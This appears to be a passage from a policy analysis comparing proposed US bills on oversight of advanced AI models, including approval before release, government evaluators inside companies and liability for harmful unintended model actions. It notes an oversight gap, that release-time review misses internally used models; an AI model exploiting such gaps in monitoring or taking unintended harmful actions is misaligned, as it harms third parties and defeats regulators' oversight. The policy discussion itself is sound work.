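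The proposals differ in when officials would become involved. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. When deciding on approval, officials could use an account written before training to tell whether the model had surprised its developer. But if the rule applied only at release, they would see nothing about models the company used only internally.

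The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would be the easiest to combine with training accounts. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could read an account before training began and check whether the company ran the tests it had promised. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which would give developers a financial reason to take their forecasts seriously. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, and at the current pace, companies would release several more generations of models before the first evaluator arrived.
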